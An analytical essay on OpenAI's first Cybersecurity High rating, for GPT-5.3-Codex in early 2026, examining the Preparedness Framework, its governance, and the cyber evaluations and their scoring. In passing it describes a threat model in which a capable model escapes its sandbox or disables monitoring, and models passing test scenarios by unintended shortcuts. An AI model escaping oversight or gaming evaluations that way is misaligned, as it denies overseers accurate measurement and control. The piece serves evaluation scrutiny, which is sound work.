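# OpenAI's first "High" cybersecurity rating: the Codex release of early 2026 and what followed

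## What Altman announced and what "High" means

On 23 January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company would release a series of products related to Codex over the coming month. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. It takes a task in ordinary language, writes and runs code, checks the result and continues until it finishes or gets stuck. The name also covers the models OpenAI builds for this work. Altman also warned that OpenAI was "going to reach the Cybersecurity High level on our preparedness framework soon" and said it had been preparing for this. VOI's *OpenAI Prepares a Series of Codex Updates and Cyber Security Reinforcement* embeds the text of his post.

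The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's published policy for testing models for dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards they need. It has two thresholds, High and the more severe Critical. OpenAI had never placed a model at High in cybersecurity, though it already treated several as High in biology and chemistry. On 5 February, thirteen days after the post, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to which it applied the High-level cybersecurity safeguards.

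Altman's post also called cybersecurity "tricky and inherently dual-use" (quoted in CISO Marketplace, 2026), meaning that the same knowledge serves defence and attack. An engineer who wants to repair a flaw, for example, often has to show first how an intruder would use it. Altman outlined a plan in two stages. OpenAI would begin with product restrictions to block people who wanted its coding models to help with a crime, such as, in Altman's example, hacking into a bank and stealing the money. Later, its "primary mitigation" would be "defensive acceleration", which meant helping people patch bugs. Altman urged people to secure their software quickly with the present models because the world would soon contain many very capable ones.

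A request that openly states a criminal aim, such as robbing a bank, is the easy case. But a hired tester and a thief can both ask a coding agent to look for a way into the same company's mail server, and their requests may be identical, so restrictions tight enough to stop the thief also hinder the tester. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), published on 10 December, had already conceded that no single kind of safeguard would be enough, and had promised a programme of wider access for people who work on defence. The second stage of the plan also has a timing problem. A patch protects a machine only once its owner installs it, and in the meantime an attacker with a similar tool can find the same bug.

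A coding agent raises these questions more sharply than a chatbot because it acts. In its cloud version, Codex works inside an isolated container, in effect a separate computer, with network access off by default. On a user's own machine, it runs commands in a sandbox that by default blocks access to the network and to files outside the current project. Users can loosen both limits, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safeguards published with the model. On 2 February, between the post and the new model's release, OpenAI also launched a desktop app for Codex. Nolan's *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models* (2026) described the app as a way to put those models in front of more users.

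### From a test score to a release

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, was in force in January 2026. It covers only what OpenAI calls severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A ransomware attack that shut a hospital group for a week would fall well below that threshold, and OpenAI leaves such cases to its ordinary usage policies and monitoring.

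OpenAI gives the closest attention to three kinds of capability, which it calls tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a system's ability to speed up AI research, including research on itself). To be tracked, a capability must offer a plausible route to severe harm that OpenAI can measure. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must either be immediate or have no workable remedy.

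OpenAI keeps a second list of research categories, which it studies but does not yet consider mature enough for thresholds. One of them, long-range autonomy, matters a good deal for cybersecurity. It is the ability to pursue a harmful goal, such as a cyberattack, through a long series of actions without human direction, deceiving people where necessary.

OpenAI's policy covers every frontier model it plans to release, and the procedure starts with automated tests. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. The company tries to test the model as a determined attacker would use it, by running a variant that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software available. It treats the result as a lower bound because someone may later find a way to get more capability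 out of the model.

When automated test scores leave doubt, OpenAI can order "deep dives," slower studies in which human experts probe the model or outside evaluators run tests too expensive to repeat for every release. These studies check whether the automated tests measure the right thing.

The automated results go into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how they are interpreted. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive. The framework calls for a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how much the tests can be trusted, so a score above a test's cutoff does not by itself mean that the model has crossed the threshold.

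If the model has crossed a threshold, a second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, matches each with the safeguards against it, gives the evidence that those safeguards work, and estimates the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group then says whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and can recommend release, more testing or stronger protection.

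The group's advice is not binding. OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and it can decide without the group, so the group cannot delay a release by failing to agree. Only the board of directors is above leadership in this procedure. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review leadership's decisions, which the board can reverse. Altman, who announced in January that a High model was coming, would therefore also decide whether its safeguards were good enough, unless he had delegated that decision.

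The framework gives examples of evidence that a safeguard works, such as how much effort a team of hired attackers needs to get past a refusal, or how quickly OpenAI closes a newly discovered loophole, but it gives no figures. OpenAI says that it sets a standard of effectiveness for each safeguard as it prepares a release, so the framework gives outside readers no standard to hold the company to. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary published the same month as the framework, judged the directions for misuse safeguards fine but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". That criticism seems right, because a High rating makes safeguards compulsory without specifying how strong they have to be.

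### The two thresholds in cybersecurity

The definitions of High and Critical use a few terms from computer security. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an intruder could use. An exploit is the code or method that uses the flaw to gain unauthorized access or control. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, so they have had zero days to prepare a fix.

A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, and OpenAI names two ways to do so, either of which is enough. The bottleneck is mostly skilled labour, because breaking into a defended network takes experienced people, who are in short supply.

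The first way is to automate cyber operations from beginning to end against reasonably hardened targets. Such a target might be a mid-sized firm that installs its updates and asks for a second code at login. A model that meets this condition can scout the firm, break in, find what is valuable and leave undetected, all without human help. Its owner can also run copies of it against many firms at once.

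The second way is to automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. A model can meet this definition without carrying out an attack itself, by finding flaws in widely used software and writing working exploits that people with no hacking skill can then use.

Critical also has two conditions, and meeting either is enough. The first is that a model equipped with tools can find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity and build working exploits for them in many hardened critical systems, without human involvement. The second is that the model, given only a broad goal such as "stop the trains in this city", can devise a new strategy for attacking a hardened target and carry it out. OpenAI announced its first Critical rating, for a model called Astra, in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026.

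OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, describes High capabilities as amplifying existing pathways to severe harm and Critical capabilities as introducing unprecedented ones. The practical requirements for the two levels differ accordingly.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| When safeguards must be in place | Before release | Already during development, whatever the plans for release |
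| Security of the model against theft and tampering | Controls meeting the High standard, from development onwards | A Critical standard, which version 2 does not yet specify |
| Misuse by people | Safeguards meeting the High standard before external release | No standard specified yet |
| Harm that the model causes on its own | Safeguards meeting the High standard for large-scale internal use | No standard specified yet |
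| Further duty | Contribute to better policies and tools for cyberdefence | Halt further development until the missing standards exist |

OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument, alone or in combination, that a High model is safe enough from misuse to release. The first is that the model refuses harmful tasks and resists attempts to get around its refusals. The second is that monitoring catches abusers before they do harm on an unacceptable scale. The third is that the company gives the capability only to people it has reason to trust. Altman's "product restrictions" fit within these categories.

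"Defensive acceleration" fits the framework less well. The framework does call for OpenAI to help defenders, but in addition to safeguards against misuse, and faster patching is not one of the three arguments. Altman's point that many capable models are coming is closer to a clause on marginal risk, which says OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. A forecast that such models are coming would not meet these conditions. To make patching the main protection, OpenAI would have to show that it lowers the risk of severe harm as effectively as restrictions do, or change the framework.

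The row on harm that the model causes on its own concerns misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. According to the framework, a model with High cyber skills and long-range autonomy might escape its sandbox or disable its monitoring software, and OpenAI would then lose its means of tracking every other risk. The wording on when this risk requires OpenAI to have misalignment safeguards in place is disputed, and the later claim that the February release broke California law depends on how that wording is read.

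OpenAI left most of the column for Critical to be written later. In April 2025 it had no model at that level and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 18 August 2026, when Astra was suspected of having reached Critical, the company said it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

In December 2025, OpenAI described High in different terms from its framework, as the ability either to develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems or to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. The first criterion is stricter than the framework, which does not require zero-days for High. The second is looser, since a model can greatly assist a human intruder without automating the intrusion. A model might therefore qualify as High under the December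 description but not under the framework, or the reverse. The framework's text governs, and the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex repeats it almost unchanged.

### Capability, risk and the rule of 2023

In version 2 of the framework, High describes what a model can do when someone tries to get the most from it, not the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. A model rated High stays High however good its safeguards become, and with good ones it may carry less risk to the public than a weaker model with none. Many reports of Altman's post loosely called High a risk level. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* does so in its headline, though the article reproduces the framework's definitions accurately.

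OpenAI also blurs the distinction between capability and risk. It calls GPT-5.3-Codex "High capability" in biology and, a few paragraphs later, "High risk" in the same field. The confusion is partly understandable, because under the framework a capability counts as High because of the risk it would add.

Another reason is that the levels did measure risk in the first version of the framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). OpenAI was to score each model low, medium, high or critical in each category, both before and after mitigations. The pre-mitigation score came from a version of the model tuned to bring out the worst risks. The post-mitigation score governed release: "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed." OpenAI could develop a model further only if it scored "high" or below after mitigation. OpenAI (2025) still gave this as its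 rule in a February 2025 report on its voluntary commitments.

OpenAI's 2023 text allowed the company to release a model that scored "high" before mitigation, provided that safeguards brought it down to "medium". The document suggests that releasing the model only to trusted parties might be enough. OpenAI could not release a model that still scored "high" with its safeguards on, but the text does not show that the company ever promised to withhold every High model.

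Version 2 abolished the second score, which OpenAI was to obtain by running the same capability tests again on the safeguarded model. OpenAI called this a "flawed approach" in its 2025 change log. A model could score low by refusing to answer the test questions, even if a patient attacker could get round its refusals. Examining each safeguard separately is the better method, but the old rule had a clear stopping point that an outsider could have checked against a published score. The new rule depends on a judgement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI also dropped "low" and "medium", saying they had played no part in its actual work.

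The cyber thresholds also changed between 2023 and 2025. In 2023, a model reached "High" if it could demonstrate high-value exploits against hardened targets without human help, such as taking over an iPhone without a tap from its owner, or if it could execute a whole operation from a detailed strategy supplied by a human. The 2025 definition no longer requires such rare exploits, and the targets need only be "reasonably" hardened, but it requires working exploitation, where a demonstration used to be enough. The "Critical" threshold clearly became easier to reach. It used to require zero-day exploits "across all software projects", which perhaps no model could ever achieve, and since 2025 it has required them only in "many" hardened critical systems.

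### "Going to reach", "hits" and "cannot rule out"

On 10 December 2025 OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. At about that time it released GPT-5.2-Codex, which it placed below that level. On 23 January 2026 Altman wrote that the company was going to reach High. On 5 February, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026). But in the system card of the same date, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold, and that it was treating the model as High because it could not rule this out.

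The last wording is the accurate one because of how the tests work. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the indicative thresholds, which the system card calls canary thresholds, on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. The card also says that excelling on all three is "necessary but not sufficient" for High. A model that fails any one of them is therefore below High, but passing all three supports only the conclusion that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that the model is High.

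Altman may have meant only that the model had triggered the safeguards for High, and in that sense "hits" is fair, but readers took it to mean more. Goldman interpreted the post to mean that OpenAI believed the model was good enough to "meaningfully enable real-world cyber harm", though the same article also quoted the company's caveat about definitive evidence.

A model that OpenAI treats as High is meant to get the same safeguards as one that has certainly reached the level. Version 2 does not list treating a model as High without certainty among the outcomes open to the Safety Advisory Group, although its list is not exhaustive. OpenAI describes the practice in a later companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it drew up to meet Californian and European law. It says there that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, even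 without direct evidence. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the High rating of February 2026 weak evidence that an AI system could by then break into a well-defended network on its own.

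## GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex, judged below High

Before GPT-5.3-Codex passed three cyber tests in February 2026, OpenAI had run the same tests on two other coding models, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.2-Codex in December. It judged both below High, but predicted each time that models would cross the threshold "in the near future".

OpenAI based its choice of tests on a study of past cyber incidents that caused severe harm. According to the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), all of these incidents required the same three skills. The attackers had to discover advanced exploits that worked against real systems, carry out an attack from beginning to end in pursuit of a goal, and work consistently enough to expand the damage or avoid discovery.

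OpenAI did not name the incidents, so outsiders cannot check the finding. If the finding is right, it explains why one failed test is enough to rule out High. But the attackers in those incidents were presumably people, and a fairly unskilled model might still do severe harm because someone can run a thousand copies of it.

OpenAI paired each skill with a test: capture-the-flag puzzles for finding exploits, an emulated network called Cyber Range for end-to-end attacks, and a public benchmark called CVE-Bench for consistency. (In the 2025 system cards, the summary table gave Cyber Range the same label as the puzzles. OpenAI corrected this in February.)

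### The three tests

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or machine to retrieve a hidden string of text called the flag. OpenAI gathered publicly available challenges that involve attacking websites, taking compiled programs apart to see how they work, exploiting running programs and breaking encryption. An in-house expert sorted them by difficulty, and by November 2025 OpenAI reported results only for the professional level. Every challenge at that level requires at least two exploitation steps in sequence, and copying a textbook example will not solve it. The model gets a Linux machine with the usual hacking tools and makes 16 attempts at each challenge. The score is pass@12, the chance that at least one attempt in a set of 12 succeeds.

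OpenAI concedes that these puzzles test isolated skills along predefined paths. A real campaign may also involve deceiving employees, covering tracks and adapting when defenders react. The challenges are also public, so a model may have seen solutions during training. In the same system card, OpenAI describes one of its biology tests as uncontaminated because it is unpublished, but makes no such claim for the CTF set.

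*CVE-Bench* (2025), by Zhu, Kellermann, Bowman and colleagues, introduced a benchmark of the same name built from 40 real web-application vulnerabilities in a US government database, all with a severity score of at least 9.0 out of 10. The model attacks a copy of the vulnerable application in a sandbox. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because it had trouble moving the rest onto its own systems. It chose the harder "zero-day" setting, in which the model is told the general goal but not what the flaw is. The name is a little misleading, since the flaws are in a public catalogue and the model just isn't told about them. OpenAI also withheld the applications' source code, so the model had to probe them from outside.

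The score on CVE-Bench is pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed, which OpenAI averaged over three attempts per task for GPT-5.2-Codex. The company's own experts considered the flaws "relatively straightforward", and the benchmark tested whether the model would find them reliably. OpenAI acknowledges that web applications are only part of the problem and that flaws in operating systems have broader operational relevance. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on self-improving hacking agents, reports that a later audit found validity problems in the benchmark's original design, which version 2.0 addressed. OpenAI used version 1.0 throughout, so its scores include any errors those problems caused.

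Cyber Range is OpenAI's own test and comes closest to a real intrusion. The model receives an abstract goal and has to make a plan, then find and combine weaknesses in an emulated network. In a scenario called Coffee Roasters, it has to break in through a vulnerable web application and then move into the system that manages the company's user accounts, despite some distractions. In Medium Command and Control, it has to direct a target machine through an intermediary over an unstable connection and then gain higher privileges on the target. The model gets 16 trials at each scenario and passes if at least one succeeds.

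The emulated networks had no defenders to notice and interrupt an intruder. They were also tidier than networks that have been in use for years, which makes the best route easier to find. These differences seriously limit Cyber Range as a test of High capability because, according to OpenAI, it did not yet contain a hardened target.

### What one success in sixteen means

The scoring rules differ so much that the same model can look weak on one test and strong on another. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of success each time it tries a task, and the tries are independent. Under pass@1 it scores 10%. In Cyber Range it passes a scenario if at least one of 16 trials succeeds, which happens about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9^16).

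| Chance of success in one try | CVE-Bench rule (pass@1) | CTF rule (pass@12) | Cyber Range rule (one success in 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 22% | 28% |
| 10% | 10% | 72% | 81% |
| 30% | 30% | 99% | over 99% |

The generous rules are reasonable for testing whether a model can do something at all, since an attacker who can retry unnoticed needs only one success. But they are a poor measure of reliability. In December, OpenAI reported results for 11 Cyber Range scenarios, of which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed nine. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt in every scenario would also pass about nine on average. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max may have been far more reliable than that, but OpenAI did not publish how many trials succeeded in each scenario.

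The number of trials can also decide a result. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI system, failed all 16 tries at the simplest Cyber Range scenario. When OpenAI retested it with 30 tries for the GPT-5 system card in August, it succeeded once, which OpenAI attributed to the extra tries.

### From 27% to 76%, and the December warning

On the CTF test, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. On Cyber Range, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed the four older scenarios for which OpenAI published a comparison, all of which GPT-5 had failed. With the new scenarios included, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed six out of eight, with one partial success.

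OpenAI gave much of the credit to compaction, a method that lets a model keep working after it has filled its context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. Hacking fills the window quickly because the model tries many paths and its commands produce long logs. Without compaction, a model loses track or has to stop. OpenAI let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to ten windows in the tests. GPT-5.2, a general model released between the two Codex models, lacked compaction and scored 11 percentage points lower on CVE-Bench, according to OpenAI's system card.

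Fouad Matin of OpenAI made the same point in an interview for Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). He called the ability to work for extended periods the "forcing function" behind the company's warning. He also said that the brute-force attacks it makes possible are easier to stop, and that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily". If he is right, the Cyber Range tests rewarded persistence where it carried the least risk of being caught, because no defenders were watching.

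The starting point of 27% may also be too low. XBOW makes an automated system for penetration testing, which means attacking a client's systems with permission to find their weaknesses. In August 2025, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, by de Moor and Ziegler, reported that the system solved 79% of the tasks on the company's internal benchmark with GPT-5, up from 55% with its previous combination of models. It also broke into nearly twice as many live targets in the same time. XBOW has a commercial interest in showing that its software makes the difference, and its benchmark is not OpenAI's. Still, its results suggest that some of the skill that appeared in OpenAI's November scores was already available in August to anyone with good enough supporting software.

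OpenAI cited the two CTF scores on 10 December, when it announced that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High. The company would work on safeguards before it had a model that needed them, and it gave no date for the first such model. The announcement was not a rating, and eight days later OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, which it judged to be below High.

A case from the same weeks shows what a model below High could already do. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) describes how Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer at the company Privy, used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and other coding agents to study a known flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. He first asked the model to identify the flaw from its patch, but this failed, even with repeated prompting. He then led it through the steps of a professional investigation, including setting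 up a test copy of the software and bombarding it with malformed inputs. The model found odd behaviour, and within a week the work had led to previously unknown vulnerabilities, which MacPherson reported to the React team.

This was real zero-day discovery, but a skilled person directed it, so it was not the automation that the framework requires for High. It is less clearly below High under OpenAI's looser December description, by which meaningful help to a human intruder could be enough. Helping an expert find unknown flaws in a week goes at least some way towards that.

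### Why OpenAI judged both models below High

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max missed the thresholds on two tests, the CTF puzzles and CVE-Bench. The Safety Advisory Group concluded from all the evidence that the model did not meet the criteria for High.

Irregular, an outside security company that tests AI models for OpenAI, also found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. The model solved 17 of Irregular's 18 easy challenges, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones. GPT-5 had done slightly better, with 17, 11 and 1. In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, the newer model was far ahead. One likely reason for the discrepancy is that Irregular did not have time to make full use of compaction, the feature that OpenAI credited with much of the improvement. Irregular's results are therefore weak support for the rating.

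The Safety Advisory Group seems to have noticed the problem, since it recommended ensuring that outside testers could draw out a model's full abilities. It also asked for harder cyber tests and faster investment in safeguards. It suggested that OpenAI explore whether to assess potential cyber harm in ways other than the two in the framework, in effect admitting that a model might become dangerous without meeting either definition of High.

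GPT-5.2-Codex came closer to the High threshold. It set a new record on the CTF test, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) no longer described the CTF result as falling short of the threshold. VentureBeat reported at the time that the model scored 87% on CVE-Bench, with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max close behind. For comparison, *CyberEvolver* lists published scores of 8 to 10% for early agents in the zero-day setting in March 2025.

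GPT-5.2-Codex did worse than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only on Cyber Range, where it passed 8 of the 11 scenarios (72.7%) and its predecessor passed 9 (81.8%). Such counts depend heavily on small decisions, as the Leaked Token scenario shows. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max first got through it by exploiting a mistake in the set-up, and OpenAI marked this as a partial success. After OpenAI repaired the scenario, the model failed it. GPT-5.2-Codex found another unintended route, and this time OpenAI recorded a full pass. The full pass seems the better decision, because a real intruder has no reason to prefer the intended route.

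OpenAI said it rated the model below High because its performance was not consistent enough. The model performed strongly on CVE-Bench but did not reach the company's threshold. "A consistent pattern of mistakes, even occasional ones," OpenAI wrote, is incompatible with attacks on the scale that High implies. The argument depends on detection, since each failed attempt gives defenders another chance to notice the attack. Money is less of an obstacle. Irregular estimated that a success with GPT-5.2-Codex cost $5.90 to $32.80 on average, including failed runs, depending on the type of challenge.

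But an average of 87% is a poor measure of consistency. A model that solves about thirty of the 34 tasks every time and never solves the rest gets roughly that score, and so does a model that can solve every task but fails about one attempt in eight. Only the second is inconsistent on tasks it can solve, so an attacker could rely on the first by using it only for the kinds of task it solves. OpenAI published the average without the results for each task, so readers cannot tell which model GPT-5.2-Codex resembles more.

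Irregular's results are stronger evidence for the below-High rating. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded in about 80% of runs on network attack and vulnerability research challenges, but in only 49% on challenges that required evading detection and defensive controls. It solved nothing in CyScenarioBench, a separate set of scenarios that require planning and carrying out a multi-stage attack under realistic constraints. An attack on a defended company would require both abilities, and OpenAI's own tests hardly measured evasion.

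### The thresholds OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI refers to thresholds for its cyber tests in the system cards for both models but does not give the threshold scores or the reasoning behind them. In the same documents, it does give the indicative threshold for one of its biology tests, a score of 36.4%, and explains that this comes from the 80th percentile of a group of human experts.

The models' scores put bounds on some of the missing numbers. The CTF threshold must have been above 76%, because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short of it. The CVE-Bench threshold must have been above 87% in December and, if OpenAI did not change it, no higher than the 90% with which GPT-5.3-Codex passed in February. But the test is small, with 34 tasks and three attempts at each. If all 102 attempts were equally hard, chance alone could move a score of 87% by about six points in either direction, which is more than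 the gap between 87% and 90%. In the GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI warned that its usual method can understate the uncertainty on very small sets of problems. GPT-5.2-Codex could therefore have met the threshold in a second run of the same test.

Outsiders can repeat only part of this work. CVE-Bench is public, but OpenAI did not name the six tasks it left out, and a researcher who uses the released model may run into refusals. The CTF challenges are public too, though OpenAI did not list the ones it chose. Cyber Range is internal, so nobody else can run it without the company's help. Even a perfect replication would reproduce the scores without showing how far each model fell below the thresholds, or whether OpenAI had set those thresholds before it saw the results, as its framework requires.

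## GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model treated as High

GPT-5.3-Codex came out seven weeks after GPT-5.2-Codex. According to OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), it was the first model the company had trained directly to identify software vulnerabilities. Earlier models presumably got their hacking skill from more general training in programming.

The new model improved unevenly at ordinary work. In the scores OpenAI published with the post, it reached 56.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, up from 56.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, the score rose from 64.0% to 77.3%. The cyber results look similarly uneven, with little gain on self-contained problems and much more on tasks that required working through a network over many steps.

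### The scores on the three tests

On the capture-the-flag puzzles, GPT-5.3-Codex only matched GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI reported "no material change in peak CTF performance". On CVE-Bench, the set of known flaws in web applications, it scored 90%, up from 87%. On Cyber Range, the emulated networks, it passed 80% of the scenarios, up from 53%.

The system card reports a tie on the capture-the-flag puzzles, but the appendix to OpenAI's launch post gives scores of 77.6% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The two documents cannot be reporting the same measurement, because GPT-5.2-Codex had already beaten its predecessor's 76% in December. OpenAI does not explain the difference. Perhaps the launch post counts single attempts, while the system card allows a model twelve attempts at each puzzle. If so, GPT-5.3-Codex could solve about the same puzzles as its predecessor but did so more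 reliably, which would be better evidence of consistency than its CVE-Bench result.

That result is weak evidence, because a rise of three percentage points is about three more successes in 102 attempts. OpenAI calls the two models comparable on this test, but also describes the slightly lower error rate as "a potential indicator for Cyber High".

Yet this small rise seems to have decided the rating. In December, CVE-Bench was the only test on which OpenAI said GPT-5.2-Codex had missed the threshold, though it may also have missed the Cyber Range threshold. If the CVE-Bench threshold stayed the same and GPT-5.3-Codex had also scored 87%, OpenAI could have rated the model below High under its own rule, however well the model did on the emulated networks.

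### Cyber Range, scenario by scenario

Most of the evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was a stronger attacker than its predecessors comes from Cyber Range. OpenAI added four scenarios for this release, so the rise from 53% to 80% is hard to interpret without separating the old scenarios from the new.

| Model | 11 older scenarios | 4 new scenarios | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 | 0 | 9 (60%) |
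| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 7 | Not fully tested | 7 (47%) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 | 0 | 8 (53%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 2 | 12 (80%) |

The 47% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, the general model that preceded GPT-5.2-Codex, is a lower bound. OpenAI had not fully tested the model on the newest scenarios and counted them as failures because partial testing suggested it was unlikely to pass, according to the system card for a later model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. On the 11 older scenarios alone, GPT-5.2 Thinking passed 64%.

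GPT-5.2-Codex's score dropped from 73% in December to 53% only because it failed all four added scenarios. On the older scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex passed two more than GPT-5.2-Codex but only one more than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. GPT-5.3-Codex passed five scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex failed, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already solved two of them, Financial Capital and HTTPS Oracle. So part of the improvement over GPT-5.2-Codex made up for what OpenAI had lost between November and December.

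A fair comparison would leave out one older scenario, Leaked Token. OpenAI's system card is inconsistent about it. The table lists GPT-5.2-Codex as passing and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as failing, but in the text OpenAI names GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as the only earlier model to solve it. The table is almost certainly right, because OpenAI's December document also calls GPT-5.2-Codex the first model to solve the scenario. The error may come from the "partial" that OpenAI gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November for taking a shortcut.

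GPT-5.2-Codex passed the Leaked Token scenario by an unintended route that OpenAI has since closed. The February table still shows that pass, so GPT-5.3-Codex probably failed a harder version of the scenario than its predecessor passed.

Without Leaked Token, 14 scenarios remain. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed nine of them, GPT-5.2-Codex seven, and GPT-5.3-Codex twelve, including all ten of the older ones. GPT-5.3-Codex passed five that GPT-5.2-Codex failed, and failed none that GPT-5.2-Codex passed. If the two models were equally good, and each scenario on which they differed were a coin toss, one of them would win all five only one time in 16. GPT-5.3-Codex also passed three that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed, and failed none that it passed, but equally good models would produce a result that one-sided one time in four. The improvement over December's GPT-5.2-Codex is therefore probably real, but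 the evidence of improvement over November's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes from only three scenarios.

In Binary Exploitation, one of the newly solved scenarios, the model has to get in by exploiting a flaw in an unfamiliar compiled program on the emulated company's network. It had to work out for itself that the program was the thing to study, which a capture-the-flag player would know from the start. OpenAI reports that earlier models succeeded only when testers gave them precise technical details that the exploit required, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without that help.

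Medium Command and Control, which all the earlier models had failed, is mostly a test of persistence. Because the connection is unstable, the model has to probe, wait and try again many times while keeping track of its progress. OpenAI describes GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model it had seen do this "reliably", but it published no count of successful trials. In two other scenarios, the model found unintended ways to finish. After OpenAI closed them, it solved one scenario as designed and failed the other.

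GPT-5.3-Codex failed the EDR Evasion scenario. EDR (endpoint detection and response) is software that watches computers for signs of an intruder. The scenario temporarily locks out an attacker who sets off too many alarms at once. Of the 15 scenarios, it looks most like an actively defended network. The model also failed CA/DNS Hijacking, an attack on the services that computers use to find and trust one another.

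These failures are more informative about the model than most of the passes. A model with a 17% chance of success per trial would fail all 16 trials only about one time in twenty. GPT-5.3-Codex therefore very probably could not get past the alarms in EDR Evasion more than occasionally, whatever it could do against an undefended network.

### Irregular's results

Irregular, the security company that had tested both earlier Codex models, gave a less impressive picture of GPT-5.3-Codex. It ran the model on self-contained challenges in three categories and tested the two GPT-5.2 models again for comparison. OpenAI published these average success rates:

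| Category | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 86% | 68% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 72% | 75% | 80% |
| Evasion of detection and defences | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking equalled or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in every category, though it had the lowest score on Cyber Range. In its own report, *Model Evaluation*, Irregular judged GPT-5.3-Codex "materially similar" to both GPT-5.2 models, neither of which OpenAI had rated High.

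The comparison is imperfect because Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex's own command-line program, with web search on, and ran the other two models in its in-house agent software. GPT-5.3-Codex also sometimes gave up or asked for hints, against its instructions, and the testers had to tell it to continue. The software and the choice of challenges can affect scores considerably. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 79% on network attacks when Irregular tested it for OpenAI in December, but 68% in the February rerun. Since the same model's score can vary by 11 points, a gap of that size between two models means little. GPT-5.3-Codex's 18-point lead over its predecessor on network attacks is larger, but I would not rely much on that either. The near-tie on evasion is probably the safest of the three comparisons.

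GPT-5.3-Codex also completed none of the multi-stage attacks in Irregular's CyScenarioBench. It often made a start, such as identifying a plausible way in, but Irregular found that it "consistently failed to maintain coherent reasoning across multiple stages" or to adapt when an early assumption turned out to be wrong. OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion from the model's runs on Cyber Range, reporting that it "sustains coherent progress through multi-step operations".

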